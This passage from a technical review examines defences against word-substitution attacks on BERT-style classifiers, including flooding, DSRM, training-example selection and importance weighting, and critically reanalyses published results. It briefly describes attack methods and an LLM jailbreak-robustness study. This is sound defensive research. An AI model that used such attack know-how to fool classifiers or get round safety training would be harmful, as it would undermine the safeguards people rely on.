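| Flooding-X | 40.0 | 16.3 | 47.8 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 46.8 | 26.5 | 42.3 |

This is the best evidence for Flooding-X. The researchers work at a different university and had no reason to favour a rival method, which beat their own on QNLI. The gains are as large as the original ones on two of the three datasets. But Yang and colleagues based their implementation on that of Liu and colleagues, so any peculiarity of the original set-up may have carried over. They did not include SST-2, the only dataset in Zhu and Rao's test of flooding alone. GBDA also depends on informative gradients, so gradient masking could still inflate these figures.

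Flooding seems able to make classifiers much more robust to standard attacks, but only under conditions that nobody has described well enough for others to recreate. Zhu and Rao's and Wang and Lin's results are the better guide for a developer who adds the line of code and picks a plausible flood level. They suggest a gain of zero to five points with BERT and none with newer models.

### Flooding on top of adversarial training

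Zhu and Rao studied flooding because of robust overfitting. During adversarial training, a model can become more resistant to perturbations of its training texts but less resistant to similar perturbations of new texts. Researchers had described this in image classifiers, and Zhu and Rao looked for it in language models.

They trained BERT on SST-2 for 100 epochs with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, using ten steps to build each perturbation of the word vectors. The loss on perturbed training sentences fell close to zero within a few epochs, while the loss on perturbed test sentences rose throughout training. They then generated fresh perturbations of the training sentences, and the models trained with FreeLB and TAVAT still classified nearly all of them correctly. When they allowed more than ten steps, accuracy dropped even on the training sentences. They concluded that the models had memorised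 the perturbed training data and adapted to one strength of attack.

Dropout and weight decay, the usual remedies for overfitting, did not help. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. At dropout rates of up to 40%, the test loss still rose. At 70% or more, the test loss fell but accuracy stayed low. Weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, made little difference at low settings and reduced accuracy at high ones.

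Flooding worked better. With a flood level of 0.1, the loss on perturbed test sentences stayed low for all three methods, and accuracy on those sentences improved. In separate runs with FreeLB, a level of 0.2 gave the lowest loss. At higher levels the model no longer fitted all the perturbed training sentences, which supports the idea that flooding works here by preventing memorisation.

Everything above concerns perturbed word vectors. Zhu and Rao also used TextFooler to attack the trained models, BERT on SST-2 and DeBERTa on AG News, again with a flood level of 0.1.

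| Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | SST-2 | SST-2 with flooding | AG News | AG News with flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 8.94 | 11.93 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| TAVAT | 14.56 | 11.24 | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| InfoBERT | 6.31 | 6.77 | 27.5 | 29.5 |

Flooding improved FreeLB and InfoBERT on both datasets and made TAVAT worse on both. The average change over the six comparisons was a drop of 0.3 points. The largest gain, for FreeLB on SST-2, was about 26 sentences, and TAVAT's drop on the same dataset was about 29. Each result is again from a single run. Zhu and Rao have no firm explanation for the TAVAT result and leave it to future work.

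The same training method can score very differently on the two kinds of test. On SST-2, BERT trained with FreeLB classified roughly 80% of sentences correctly when the attacker perturbed the word vectors, but only 9% to 12% when TextFooler replaced words. So flooding can eliminate robust overfitting, as measured on vectors, and still leave a classifier almost as easy to fool with synonyms as before.

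## DSRM: training against the worst shift in the mix of clean examples

Adversarial training is slow because it searches for the worst change to each text's word vectors. *DSRM* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) proposed a faster method, distribution shift risk minimization, which instead searches for the most harmful mix of clean texts by changing how much each one counts. The paper reported that the method beat both adversarial training and Flooding-X, but two other groups that reran it found much smaller gains.

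### The worst mix of examples

The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a classifier can do well overall while failing on a small group of texts. In distributionally robust optimisation, the developer chooses a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of other mixes of data, called the uncertainty set, and trains against whichever mix gives the highest loss. If the mixes differ only in the weights $q_i$ they give to the $n$ training examples, the objective is

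$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i L_i(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{Q} = \Bigl\{q : q_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i q_i = 1,\ D(q, u) \le \epsilon\Bigr\}$$

where $u$ gives every example the weight $1/n$ and $D$ measures the distance between two mixes.

Suppose there are three training texts, A, B and C, with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.70. Let $D$ be the share of the total weight that has to move to turn one mix into the other, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.3. The weighted loss rises fastest when weight moves from the text with the lowest loss to the text with the highest, so the worst mix takes 0.3 from A and gives it to C:

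| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.70 |
| Worst mix | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.633 | 1.06 |

The next update then depends mostly on C. If that update lowers C's loss to 0.4, B becomes the hardest text and gets the extra weight in the following step.

Training against the worst mix of examples works well when the texts that matter are already in the training data but are rare. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, used a version of SST-2 in which the word "So," at the start of a sentence went with a positive label in about 95% of the data. An ordinarily trained network had an average accuracy of 95.1% but only 2.2% on its worst group of sentences. Their method, in which a second network chooses the weights, raised accuracy on the worst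 group to 50.7% but lowered the average to 86.6%.

Choosing the uncertainty set is difficult. Michel and colleagues warn that sets defined only by a distance tend to be too pessimistic, because they include mixes that no classifier could learn or that would never occur in practice, such as one made up mostly of mislabelled texts.

### How DSRM finds its weights

Gao and colleagues define their objective with the Wasserstein distance, the same measure that Xu and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. To make it practical, they treat all pairs of texts as equally far apart. The distance then reduces to the share of weight that moves, and the exact answer is the one in the table. They instead give the solution as

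$$q^* = u + \epsilon\,\frac{\ell}{\|\ell\|}, \qquad \ell = (L_1, \dots, L_n)$$

so each text gains weight in proportion to its loss. They describe this as a first-order approximation, but the weighted loss is linear in the weights, so that step loses nothing. The problem is that losses are positive, so every weight goes up. In the three-text example, $\|\ell\|$ is 1.5 and the new weights are 0.373, 0.433 and 0.613. They add up to 1.42 and give a loss of 1.15, which is higher than the true worst case. Rescaling them to add up to one brings the loss down to 0.81. Most of the apparent increase therefore comes from counting the whole batch more heavily, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. Michel and colleagues point out this risk and rescale the weights within each batch to avoid it.

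The published algorithm does something different again. It uses a validation set, a tenth of the training data, which contains only clean texts. Each training step has six parts:

1. Draw a batch of training texts (16, or 8 for IMDB) and give each a weight of 1.
2. Update a copy of the network on this batch in the ordinary way.
3. Compute the copy's loss $V$ on a batch of validation texts (64, or 32 for IMDB).
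4. Differentiate $V$ with respect to the weights of the training texts.
5. Change the weights in the direction that raises $V$.
6. Update the real network on the same training batch with the changed weights.

With plain gradient descent, learning rate $\tau$ and step size $\eta$, the fifth part gives

$$w_i = 1 + \eta\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial w_i} = 1 - \eta\tau\, a_i, \qquad a_i = \nabla V(\theta')^\top \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

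where $\theta'$ are the copy's parameters after its update. WETAR's weights depend on nearly the same dot product, but with the opposite sign. WETAR favours texts that help with the validation set, whereas DSRM favours texts that hurt. A batch with dot products of 0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and 0 gets weights of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0 from WETAR. With $\eta\tau = 1$, DSRM's weights are 0.4, 0.8, 1.3 and 1, and the resulting update lowers the validation loss by only a fiftieth as much as an update with equal weights.

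This also changes which texts get the most weight. Gao and colleagues attribute their results to the model focusing more on texts with a higher loss. The formula for $q^*$ fits this explanation, but the algorithm lowers a difficult text's weight if learning from it would help with other texts. Mislabelled texts, which WETAR tends to ignore, can gain weight.

Two details of the algorithm are unclear. As printed, it never resets the copy to match the real network, so the two would drift apart during training, but in the text, both updates start from the same parameters. In the derivation, $\epsilon$ limits the distance between mixes, but in the appendix it is a loss threshold with values between 0.8 and 1.5. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) reran the method in *SemRoDe* and describe it as changing the weights only when the loss is below the threshold. On that reading, DSRM resembles flooding,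 which also changes training only when the loss is below a set level.

### Where the proof ends

Gao and colleagues justify the method with a short proof about perturbed word vectors. Let $\rho(\theta)$ be the adversarial loss, the one that adversarial training minimises, with perturbations of the word vectors $X$ no longer than $\epsilon$. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of clean texts and $P_f$ the distribution of perturbed ones. Moving each text to its own perturbed version turns $P_0$ into $P_f$, and no text moves further than $\epsilon$, so

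$$W(P_0, P_f) \le \epsilon$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. $P_f$ is therefore one of the distributions within $\epsilon$ of $P_0$, and the worst of these must be at least as bad:

$$\rho(\theta) \le \rho_{DS}(\theta) = \max_{W(P_0, P) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim P}\, L(f_\theta(X), y)$$

The argument is sound up to this point, and the connection was already known. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) credits Staib and Jegelka (2017) with showing that adversarial training is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation with a Wasserstein set.

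The proof no longer applies once Gao and colleagues replace "every distribution within $\epsilon$" with "every reweighting of the training texts", because a perturbed text is not in the training set and no reweighting can give it any probability. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) notes that Wasserstein sets contain distributions that put probability on points outside the data. According to *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), sets based on the usual divergences, which compare probabilities point by point, exclude all such distributions.

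For example, suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.01 on every training text, but each text has a near-synonym version with a loss of 3. The adversarial loss is 3, yet every reweighting of the training texts gives a loss of 0.01. The maximum over reweightings can therefore be arbitrarily far below the adversarial loss, so it is not an upper bound. Treating all pairs of texts as equally distant removes the other link to the proof, because $\epsilon$ then no longer limits how far a word vector can move.

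The remaining argument for DSRM is an analogy. Gao and colleagues reason that an attacker pushes texts towards regions of high loss, so the perturbed distribution puts more probability there than the clean one does. Giving more weight to clean texts in those regions might therefore prepare the classifier for the attacker's texts. This would be convincing if clean texts lay so close together that a perturbed text usually landed near another clean one, but TextFooler often inserts words that are rare in the training data, so there may be few clean texts nearby. There are also proofs that, under certain conditions, reweighting has no effect on the final classifier once a network fits all its training data.

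Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues describe a similar gap in coverage for large language models. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, they argue that adversarial training fails against simple tricks, such as putting a request in the past tense, because the training set covers too little of the data distribution. Reweighting alone cannot widen that coverage.

### The reported results

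Gao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for eight epochs on four datasets, with three random seeds per method. They attacked the whole SST-2 test set and 1,000 texts from each of the other datasets, using TextAttack's default settings.

| Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | SST-2 | QNLI | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 5.7 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 28.6 |
| PGD | 8.3 | 14.3 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
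| FreeLB | 8.5 | 12.8 | 35.0 | 34.8 |
| FreeLB++ | 14.3 | 16.4 | 45.3 | 51.5 |
| TAVAT | 12.5 | – | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| InfoBERT | 12.5 | 18.0 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Flooding-X | 28.4 | 25.6 | 45.5 | 42.4 |
| DSRM | 32.8 | 27.6 | 56.3 | 62.9 |

DSRM was also the best method on all four datasets under TextBugger and on three under BERT-Attack. The exception was QNLI, where it reached 20.4%, a point behind FreeLB. Clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.5% on SST-2 and by half a point or less on QNLI and AG News, but rose from 92.1% to 93.4% on IMDB.

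DSRM's lead over Flooding-X ranges from 2 points on QNLI to 20 on AG News, but the larger differences are hard to trust. Gao and colleagues say they reproduced the baselines from open-source code, but their three Flooding-X accuracies on AG News (42.4%, 27.4% and 62.2%) are identical to Liu and colleagues' original figures, which Yang and colleagues reprinted. On IMDB, the TextBugger figure is identical and the other two are exactly five points higher than the originals. FreeLB++'s 51.5% on AG News also matches the figure in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce so many matches. If these numbers come from earlier papers, the table compares defences that faced attackers with different limits.

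The DSRM paper's Flooding-X results on SST-2 and QNLI differ from those in the original paper and look like new runs. On SST-2, the gain over undefended BERT was 23 points, close to the 24 that Liu and colleagues reported and far from Zhu and Rao's finding of no benefit. But this support is not fully independent, because Qi Zhang co-wrote both the DSRM and Flooding-X papers.

The only ablation of DSRM itself varied the size of the shift. Increasing it up to 0.2 improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Beyond that, robustness kept rising but clean accuracy fell. Gao and colleagues also plotted the loss during training on SST-2 and IMDB. Ordinary fine-tuning began to overfit after one epoch, while DSRM kept the training and test losses closer together and made the test loss vary less across texts. This suggests that DSRM limits how closely the model fits the training data, as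 flooding does. The algorithm's weights would have this effect because they hold back the most useful updates.

### Training time

In their abstract, Gao and colleagues say that DSRM cuts training time by up to 70% compared with the best adversarial training methods. Their timings for one epoch support this for FreeLB++ on two of the three datasets:

| Seconds per epoch | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
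|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 227 | 371 | 816 |
| DSRM | 607 | 1,013 | 2,744 |
| TAVAT | 829 | 1,439 | 2,811 |
| FreeLB | 911 | 1,558 | 3,151 |
| PGD | 1,142 | 1,980 | 4,236 |
| FreeLB++ | 2,278 | 3,802 | 5,348 |

DSRM took 73% less time than FreeLB++ on SST-2 and IMDB, and 49% less on AG News. It took 27% less time than TAVAT on SST-2, but only 2% less on AG News. The table leaves out Flooding-X, the strongest competing method on SST-2 and QNLI, which is much faster if the search for a flood level is not counted. DSRM takes about three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

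Formento and colleagues confirmed DSRM's speed per epoch. For seven epochs on MR, DSRM took 2.4 times as long as ordinary training and 81% less time than FreeLB++. But they trained DSRM for 50 epochs to get their robustness results on MR. At the same speed, that would take about a third longer than seven epochs of FreeLB++.

### Two reruns

Both groups that reran DSRM were proposing defences of their own. Formento and colleagues trained BERT to give similar internal representations to clean and adversarial examples. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) added random noise inside the network at test time to disrupt the attacker's search. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, first without a defence and then with DSRM.

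| Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | SST-2 | MR | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 5.7 → 32.8 | – | 28.6 → 62.9 | 10.3 → 56.3 |
| Formento and colleagues | 11.4 → 27.4 | 13.8 → 20.0 | 30.4 → 37.4 | – |
| Hoang and colleagues | – | – | 36.8 → 38.0 | 11.9 → 26.0 |

The disagreement is largest on AG News, where the original gain of 34 points shrank to 7 in one rerun and 1 in the other. Formento and colleagues measured 52.8% for FreeLB++ on that dataset, 15 points more than DSRM, whereas Gao and colleagues had put DSRM 11 points ahead. The undefended models did slightly better in the reruns than in the original, so a harsher attack cannot explain the disagreement. On IMDB, Hoang and colleagues found a real but smaller gain, which left DSRM three points behind FreeLB.

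The loss threshold may account for some of the difference. Formento and colleagues found that the published value gave no improvement in accuracy under attack. They raised it to 50 on SST-2 and AG News, which in effect removed it, and set it to 0.5 on MR, where the high value did not work. They then kept the best-performing model, which should have favoured DSRM. Their results come from one run per model and 500 attacked texts, so differences of a few points mean little. In their RoBERTa tests, DSRM raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.0% to 25.2% on MR and from 14.2% to 24.8% on SST-2.

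Together, the reruns suggest that DSRM gives a gain of between 1 and 16 points. None of the three groups tested it with an attack designed to defeat it or with a label-only attack, and none reported how confident its predictions were. Confidence matters because *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) raised a classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.8% to 16.6% by changing only its confidence.

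No one tested whether the worst mix causes the gain, for example by using random weights or reversing the shift. WETAR in effect reverses the shift, and it also improved robustness with a clean validation set. If opposite rules for choosing the weights both improve robustness, the benefit may come from something the two methods share, such as uneven weights that change at every step.

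## Which training examples help and which hurt resistance to attack

The results for WETAR and DSRM do not show which texts make a classifier robust. In *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*, Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly. They sorted the training texts by how easily small perturbations disrupted the classifier's predictions, then trained new classifiers on each group alone.

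### Scoring each text during training

They fine-tuned BERT in the ordinary way for ten epochs. After each epoch $t$, they used PGD with eight steps to perturb the word vectors of every training text, and recorded the resulting adversarial loss $\ell_{i,t}$. The perturbations served only as a measurement, and the classifier never trained on them. Each text then has a sensitivity, which is its average adversarial loss over $T$ epochs, and a variability, which is the spread around that average:

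$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i,t}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\ell_{i,t}-\mu_i)^2}$$

Robust examples have low sensitivity and low variability. Non-robust examples, which make up most of SST-2, have high sensitivity and moderate variability. Swing examples have high variability because the classifier resists the perturbation after some epochs but not others.

The layout comes from *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, 2020), which maps training examples by how a model handles them during training. In that work, ambiguous examples helped most with data unlike the training set, and examples that were hard for the model to learn often had wrong labels.

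The most robust SST-2 texts are blunt, such as "have a great time" and "a lovely and beautifully photographed romance". The least robust include "is tragically" and "hard-driving narcissism is a given". Zheng and colleagues print ten texts from each group, and nine of the robust texts are positive while all ten non-robust texts are negative. The groups may therefore differ in class balance as well as clarity, but the paper does not report the balance.

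### Training on one group at a time

They trained BERT from scratch on each of three groups. Each group was the half of the data that ranked highest for one property, so the groups overlapped. QQP is a dataset of question pairs, and the classifier decides whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing.

| Training data | SST-2 clean (%) | SST-2 under TextFooler (%) | QQP clean (%) | QQP under TextFooler (%) |
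|---|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 92.1 | 6.1 | 90.1 | 20.8 |
| Most robust half | 91.1 | 23.9 | 75.5 | 28.7 |
| Most swing half | 91.6 | 17.2 | 88.9 | 20.6 |
| Most non-robust half | 93.1 | 4.7 | 86.2 | 18.3 |
| All texts, with FreeLB | 91.7 | 29.4 | 90.2 | 27.4 |

On SST-2, training on only the robust half of the examples nearly quadrupled accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by one point. Training on the non-robust half gave the best clean accuracy and the worst accuracy under attack. Its high clean accuracy also means that few of its labels can be wrong. The two halves are the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the 19-point gap in accuracy under attack, although a random half would have been a useful control.

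The QQP result is much weaker, because an 8-point gain in robustness came with a 15-point loss in clean accuracy. No attack could change the output of a classifier that always gave the same answer, so the gain may only reflect a bias towards one class. Zheng and colleagues also say that the robust half beat FreeLB on QQP, but in their main results FreeLB scores 36.4% on that dataset under the same attack, compared with 28.7% for the robust half.

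On SST-2, accuracy under attack was 9.9% after training on the most robust 10% of examples, 11.5% with the most robust 30%, 23.9% with the most robust 50%, and 6.1% with the full dataset. The paper doesn't report the variation between runs, so some of the jump at 50% could be chance.

Perturbing the texts added information. When Zheng and colleagues instead ranked texts by their ordinary training loss, the half with low, steady losses gave 12.7% on SST-2 and 14.5% on QQP. The QQP figure is lower than with no selection.

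### Overfitting the easy texts

Robust examples help a lot on their own, but Zheng and colleagues argue that ordinary training on the full dataset makes poor use of them because the classifier memorises their simple patterns before it has learned the features that would make it robust. When they trained on the robust half alone, the training loss soon approached zero and the test loss rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting, but accuracy under attack was still improving. Flooding at a level of 0.2 kept the test loss lower and improved robustness further.

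In a second experiment, they trained one model on the two halves alternately, two epochs at a time. Each block of robust texts improved accuracy under attack, even after a block of non-robust ones, but the effect shrank as the loss on the robust texts neared zero. Training on one half also raised the loss on the other, and flooding reduced this conflict.

These curves show that limiting the fit to robust texts helps, but not why. Nobody measured "simple patterns" and "robust features" separately. Test loss can also rise because the classifier becomes more confident in the same few wrong answers, without any change in what it has learned about words.

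### The mitigation algorithm

The defence built on this idea restrains the classifier only on the robust examples:

1. Fine-tune BERT for ten epochs and record every training text's adversarial loss after each one.
2. Rank the texts and mark the most robust 30% (SST-2) or 50% (QQP and AG News).
3. Discard this model and start again from the pre-trained BERT, using all the training texts for five epochs.
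4. Apply the ordinary loss $L_i$ to unmarked texts.
5. Apply a restricted loss to marked texts, using either flooding or label smoothing.

The flooding version replaces the loss of a marked text with $|L_i - 0.2| + 0.2$. As written, the floor applies to each text separately, whereas Flooding-X applies it to the batch average. Once the correct class has a probability of about 82%, raising that probability further no longer lowers the loss.

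Label smoothing changes the target probabilities. With $C$ classes and smoothing parameter $\alpha$, the target for the correct class is

$$1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

and every other class gets $\alpha/C$. Zheng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8, a very high value. On a two-class task the classifier should then give the correct answer only 60%, and on AG News only 40%, with 20% for each of the other three classes.

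They attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset:

| Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | SST-2 | QQP | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 6.1 | 20.8 | 14.7 |
| PGD | 18.1 | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB | 29.4 | 36.4 | 33.2 |
| InfoBERT | 18.3 | 36.3 | 25.1 |
| Flooding on robust texts | 46.8 | 39.4 | 76.6 |
| Label smoothing on robust texts | 47.3 | 44.5 | 79.4 |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of undefended BERT's. Under BERT-Attack, accuracy on AG News rose from 4.1% to 75.4% with label smoothing, a larger gain than WETAR, Flooding-X or DSRM reported on the same dataset.

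The choice of texts to flood matters. On SST-2, flooding the most robust 30% gave 46.8%, while flooding the most non-robust 30% gave 14.0% and the most swing 30% gave 7.9%. Robustness also fell when the flooded share grew too large, so flooding every text works less well, which could help explain why it did so little for Zhu and Rao. These results are not independent support for flooding, because several of the same researchers, including Qin Liu, wrote *Flooding-X*. The 30% used for SST-2 was also the best of the three shares they tested under attack, which probably inflates the result a little.

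The larger doubt is that the apparent robustness may come from gradient masking, in which the classifier's probabilities steer the attack away from useful swaps. The method trains the classifier to give low confidence to obvious texts and high confidence to difficult ones, which reverses the normal pattern. Suppose the classifier gives a plainly positive review a 60% probability of being positive, and TextFooler replaces "charming" with "quaint". The review now looks more like the difficult texts, so that probability might rise. TextFooler would then discard the swap, even if it was a step towards a successful attack. The effect would be largest for the robust group, which matches the results. Zheng and colleagues report neither the classifier's confidence nor a label-only attack, so this remains possible.

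The method is also slow, despite its simple loss. Ten epochs of scoring take about 90 forward and backward passes per text, twice as many as five epochs of adversarial training with eight-step PGD.

### What makes a text easy to attack

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, asked a related question about unseen texts: can a defender predict which ones an attacker will find easy? They define a text's attackability by the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer:

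$$\hat\delta(x) = \min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x),\; f(x') \ne f(x)} G(x, x')$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of altered texts that the attack's rules allow, and $G$ is a distance in meaning, such as one minus the cosine similarity. For TextFooler, a text counted as attackable if this distance was below 0.15 and robust if it was above 0.35.

Measuring the distance requires many attacks, so the researchers trained a small network to predict attackability from a classifier's summary vector. They trained it using BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet and tested it on a fourth model, Electra. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are attackable with the share of attackable texts that are flagged. The network scored 0.46 on SST-2, compared with 0.24 for Electra's own confidence, and 0.52 compared with 0.46 on a set of tweets labelled by emotion. A classifier's uncertainty about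 a text is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker can change its answer.

The detector's advantage disappeared under the BAE attack. On SST-2, the detector and two confidence-based measures all scored 0.555. A detector that flagged every text would get the same score if 38% of the texts were attackable. The rankings of texts under TextFooler and BAE were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.17.

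Raina and Gales trace this to each attack's rules, which determine the replacement words it can use. A text is attackable if one of those words changes the classifier's answer, so it can be easy for one attack and hard for another. Four attacks separately fooled BERT on 64% to 81% of the SST-2 texts it had classified correctly, and at least one succeeded on 96%. Some texts seem hard for all four, since at least one attack would have succeeded on 99.7% if their successes were independent.

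For images, by contrast, Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, found correlations above 0.8 between the rankings from different attacks, probably because all of the attacks can change the same pixels. The scores in Zheng and colleagues' method may also transfer poorly to word-swap attacks, because they come from perturbed word vectors.

### Selecting data since 2024

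Attackable examples can be the most useful in adversarial training. In Raina and Gales' image experiments, attacking only the 40% of images their detector ranked as most attackable gave competitive robustness. This is consistent with the benefit of robust texts in ordinary training, because only adversarial training uses altered versions of the attackable examples.

Most later work has followed this route and concerns images. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) chooses which examples to perturb with PGD and criticises earlier methods for relying on uncertainty estimates that can be unreliable early in training. *PUMA* (2024) removes training images by their distance from the class boundary. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that ten times as much data lowered attack success by only about 3.2% on average, and that some models trained on smaller,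 curated datasets beat others trained on much larger ones.

For text, the clearest recent result comes from large language models. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour. Training on the 16 most likely to elicit the behaviour gave 78% robustness, compared with 39% for the 16 least likely. Training on just one good prompt per behaviour gave 46%, more than the 16 least likely did. The choice of prompts therefore mattered more than their number, but these were generated attacks, not clean examples. No work from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment of pruning clean text to resist word substitution.

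### Borderline texts or clear ones?

Xu and colleagues found that WETAR gives most weight to texts near the other class, whereas Zheng and colleagues attribute robustness to the clearest texts. Both findings can be true because they measure different things. A WETAR weight reflects only how useful a text is at that point in training, so "have a great time" loses its weight once the classifier has learned it, however much it helped earlier. Zheng and colleagues' pruning experiment measures what the classifier learns from a whole group of texts when the others are removed.

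The finished defences are also more alike than their explanations suggest, because both stop the classifier from fitting easy texts ever more closely. WETAR gives little weight to texts already learned, and the flooding version of the mitigation algorithm reverses the training update once a robust text passes 82%. The main difference is in which texts to keep, since a developer who pruned by WETAR's weights would probably discard many of the texts in the robust half.

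One study of whole datasets supports keeping borderline texts. In *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, Dang, Le and Le (2024) sampled many small training sets from nine collections, computed 13 features of each and fine-tuned classifiers on them. They could then use a simple model to predict the average success rate of four attacks from these features, with an error of about 4.5 percentage points for BERT on unfamiliar collections. They list the separation between classes and the number of distinct words among the features most clearly related to attack success. In their illustration, the dataset with better-separated clusters produced the more vulnerable classifier. Removing borderline texts should increase that separation and so make a classifier more vulnerable. But the nine collections also differ in task and text length, so a correlation across them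 may not hold within one dataset.

An experiment on SST-2 could settle the matter. A researcher would record each text's average WETAR weight and its sensitivity, and check whether the two rankings are opposed. The researcher would then train new classifiers, with the ordinary loss and equal class balance, on the half with the largest WETAR weights, the half with the smallest, the robust half and a random half. If the robust half did best and the high-weight half did no better than the random one, WETAR's benefit would have to come from changing the weights during training, not from the lasting value of borderline texts. If the high-weight half did best, the case for clear texts would be doubtful. The researcher should also run a label-only attack. If all four classifiers resisted it equally well, the choice of texts would mainly have affected TextFooler's search.

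## Whether example weights still matter once a network fits all its training data

Reweighting defences assume that training with different example weights produces a different classifier. This may be false for a network large enough to classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with very unequal example weights and found that the effect of the weights faded as training went on. Later proofs explain this fading in simplified networks, under conditions that only some of the defences meet.

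### Weights that wear off

In their main experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Every cat image had one weight and every dog image another. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They trained nine networks with each weighting for 1,000 epochs and recorded the share of test images each network labelled "dog".

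Early in training, the weights had a large effect on this share. By the end, they had no clear relation to it, even on random noise or photographs of other objects. On average, 82% of the weightings gave the same label to a given test photograph, compared with 78% of networks that shared a weighting but started from different random parameters. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine networks, which remove some random variation. Even so, the choice of weights seems to have mattered no more than the random start.

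Byrd and Lipton saw the same thing with text when they fine-tuned BERT on the sentence pairs in MRPC, again weighting the two classes unequally. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four.

Several changes to training affected the fading:

- Early stopping preserved the effect. In a test with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, where one class counted more in both training and testing, weighting improved the score at first, but the benefit later disappeared. Some networks took 200 epochs to settle.
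- L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, preserved part of the effect. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfactory, because the developer would have to control the weighting through a setting that has no obvious connection with it.
- Dropout made no difference.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some effect for 1,000 epochs in one type of network. The reason is unclear.
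- Removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the network favoured the other, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not correct this.

### A boundary between two texts

A classifier with two parameters shows why weights fade. Suppose each text is a point $x$ on a line, and the classifier's score is $\theta x + b$, with positive scores meaning "positive". There is a negative text at $-1$ and a positive text at $+1$. Let $m_-=\theta-b$ and $m_+=\theta+b$ be the scores in favour of their correct classes. The positive text has a weight of 10 and the negative text a weight of 1. With an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy once a text is well fitted, training minimises

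$$10\,e^{-m_+} + e^{-m_-} = e^{-(m_+ - 2.3)} + e^{-m_-}$$

Since $\ln 10 = 2.3$, the extra weight has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the positive text's score. Training can always lower the loss by raising both scores, so they grow without limit, and a fixed difference of 2.3 matters less and less. Starting from $\theta=b=0$ and taking very small steps, the scores after training time $t$ (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate) are $m_+=\ln(1+20t)$ and $m_-=\ln(1+2t)$. The boundary lies where the classifier's score is zero:

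| Training time | $m_+$ | $m_-$ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | −0.47 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.0 | −0.27 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 5.3 | −0.18 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 7.6 | −0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8 | 14.5 | −0.07 |

With equal weights, the boundary would be at 0 throughout. The unequal weights first push it towards the negative text, and it then drifts back very slowly. It ends at the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Texts further away do not affect this final position. If there were another positive text at $+3$, its score would grow faster than the others, and its loss would become negligible whatever its weight.

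Deleting a text can change the final boundary even when giving it a tiny weight would not. With texts at $-1$, $+1$ and $+3$, any positive weight on the middle one leaves the final boundary at 0. If the developer deletes it, the boundary moves to $+1$, halfway between the remaining two. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing examples had a lasting effect.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general version for linear classifiers. It requires that some linear boundary separates the classes, and that the weights are fixed and lie between $1/M$ and $M$. If $\theta_t$ holds the parameters after $t$ steps and $\theta^*$ is the maximum-margin direction, then, up to a constant factor,

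$$\left\|\frac{\theta_t}{\|\theta_t\|}-\theta^*\right\| \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log n + D_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\log t}$$

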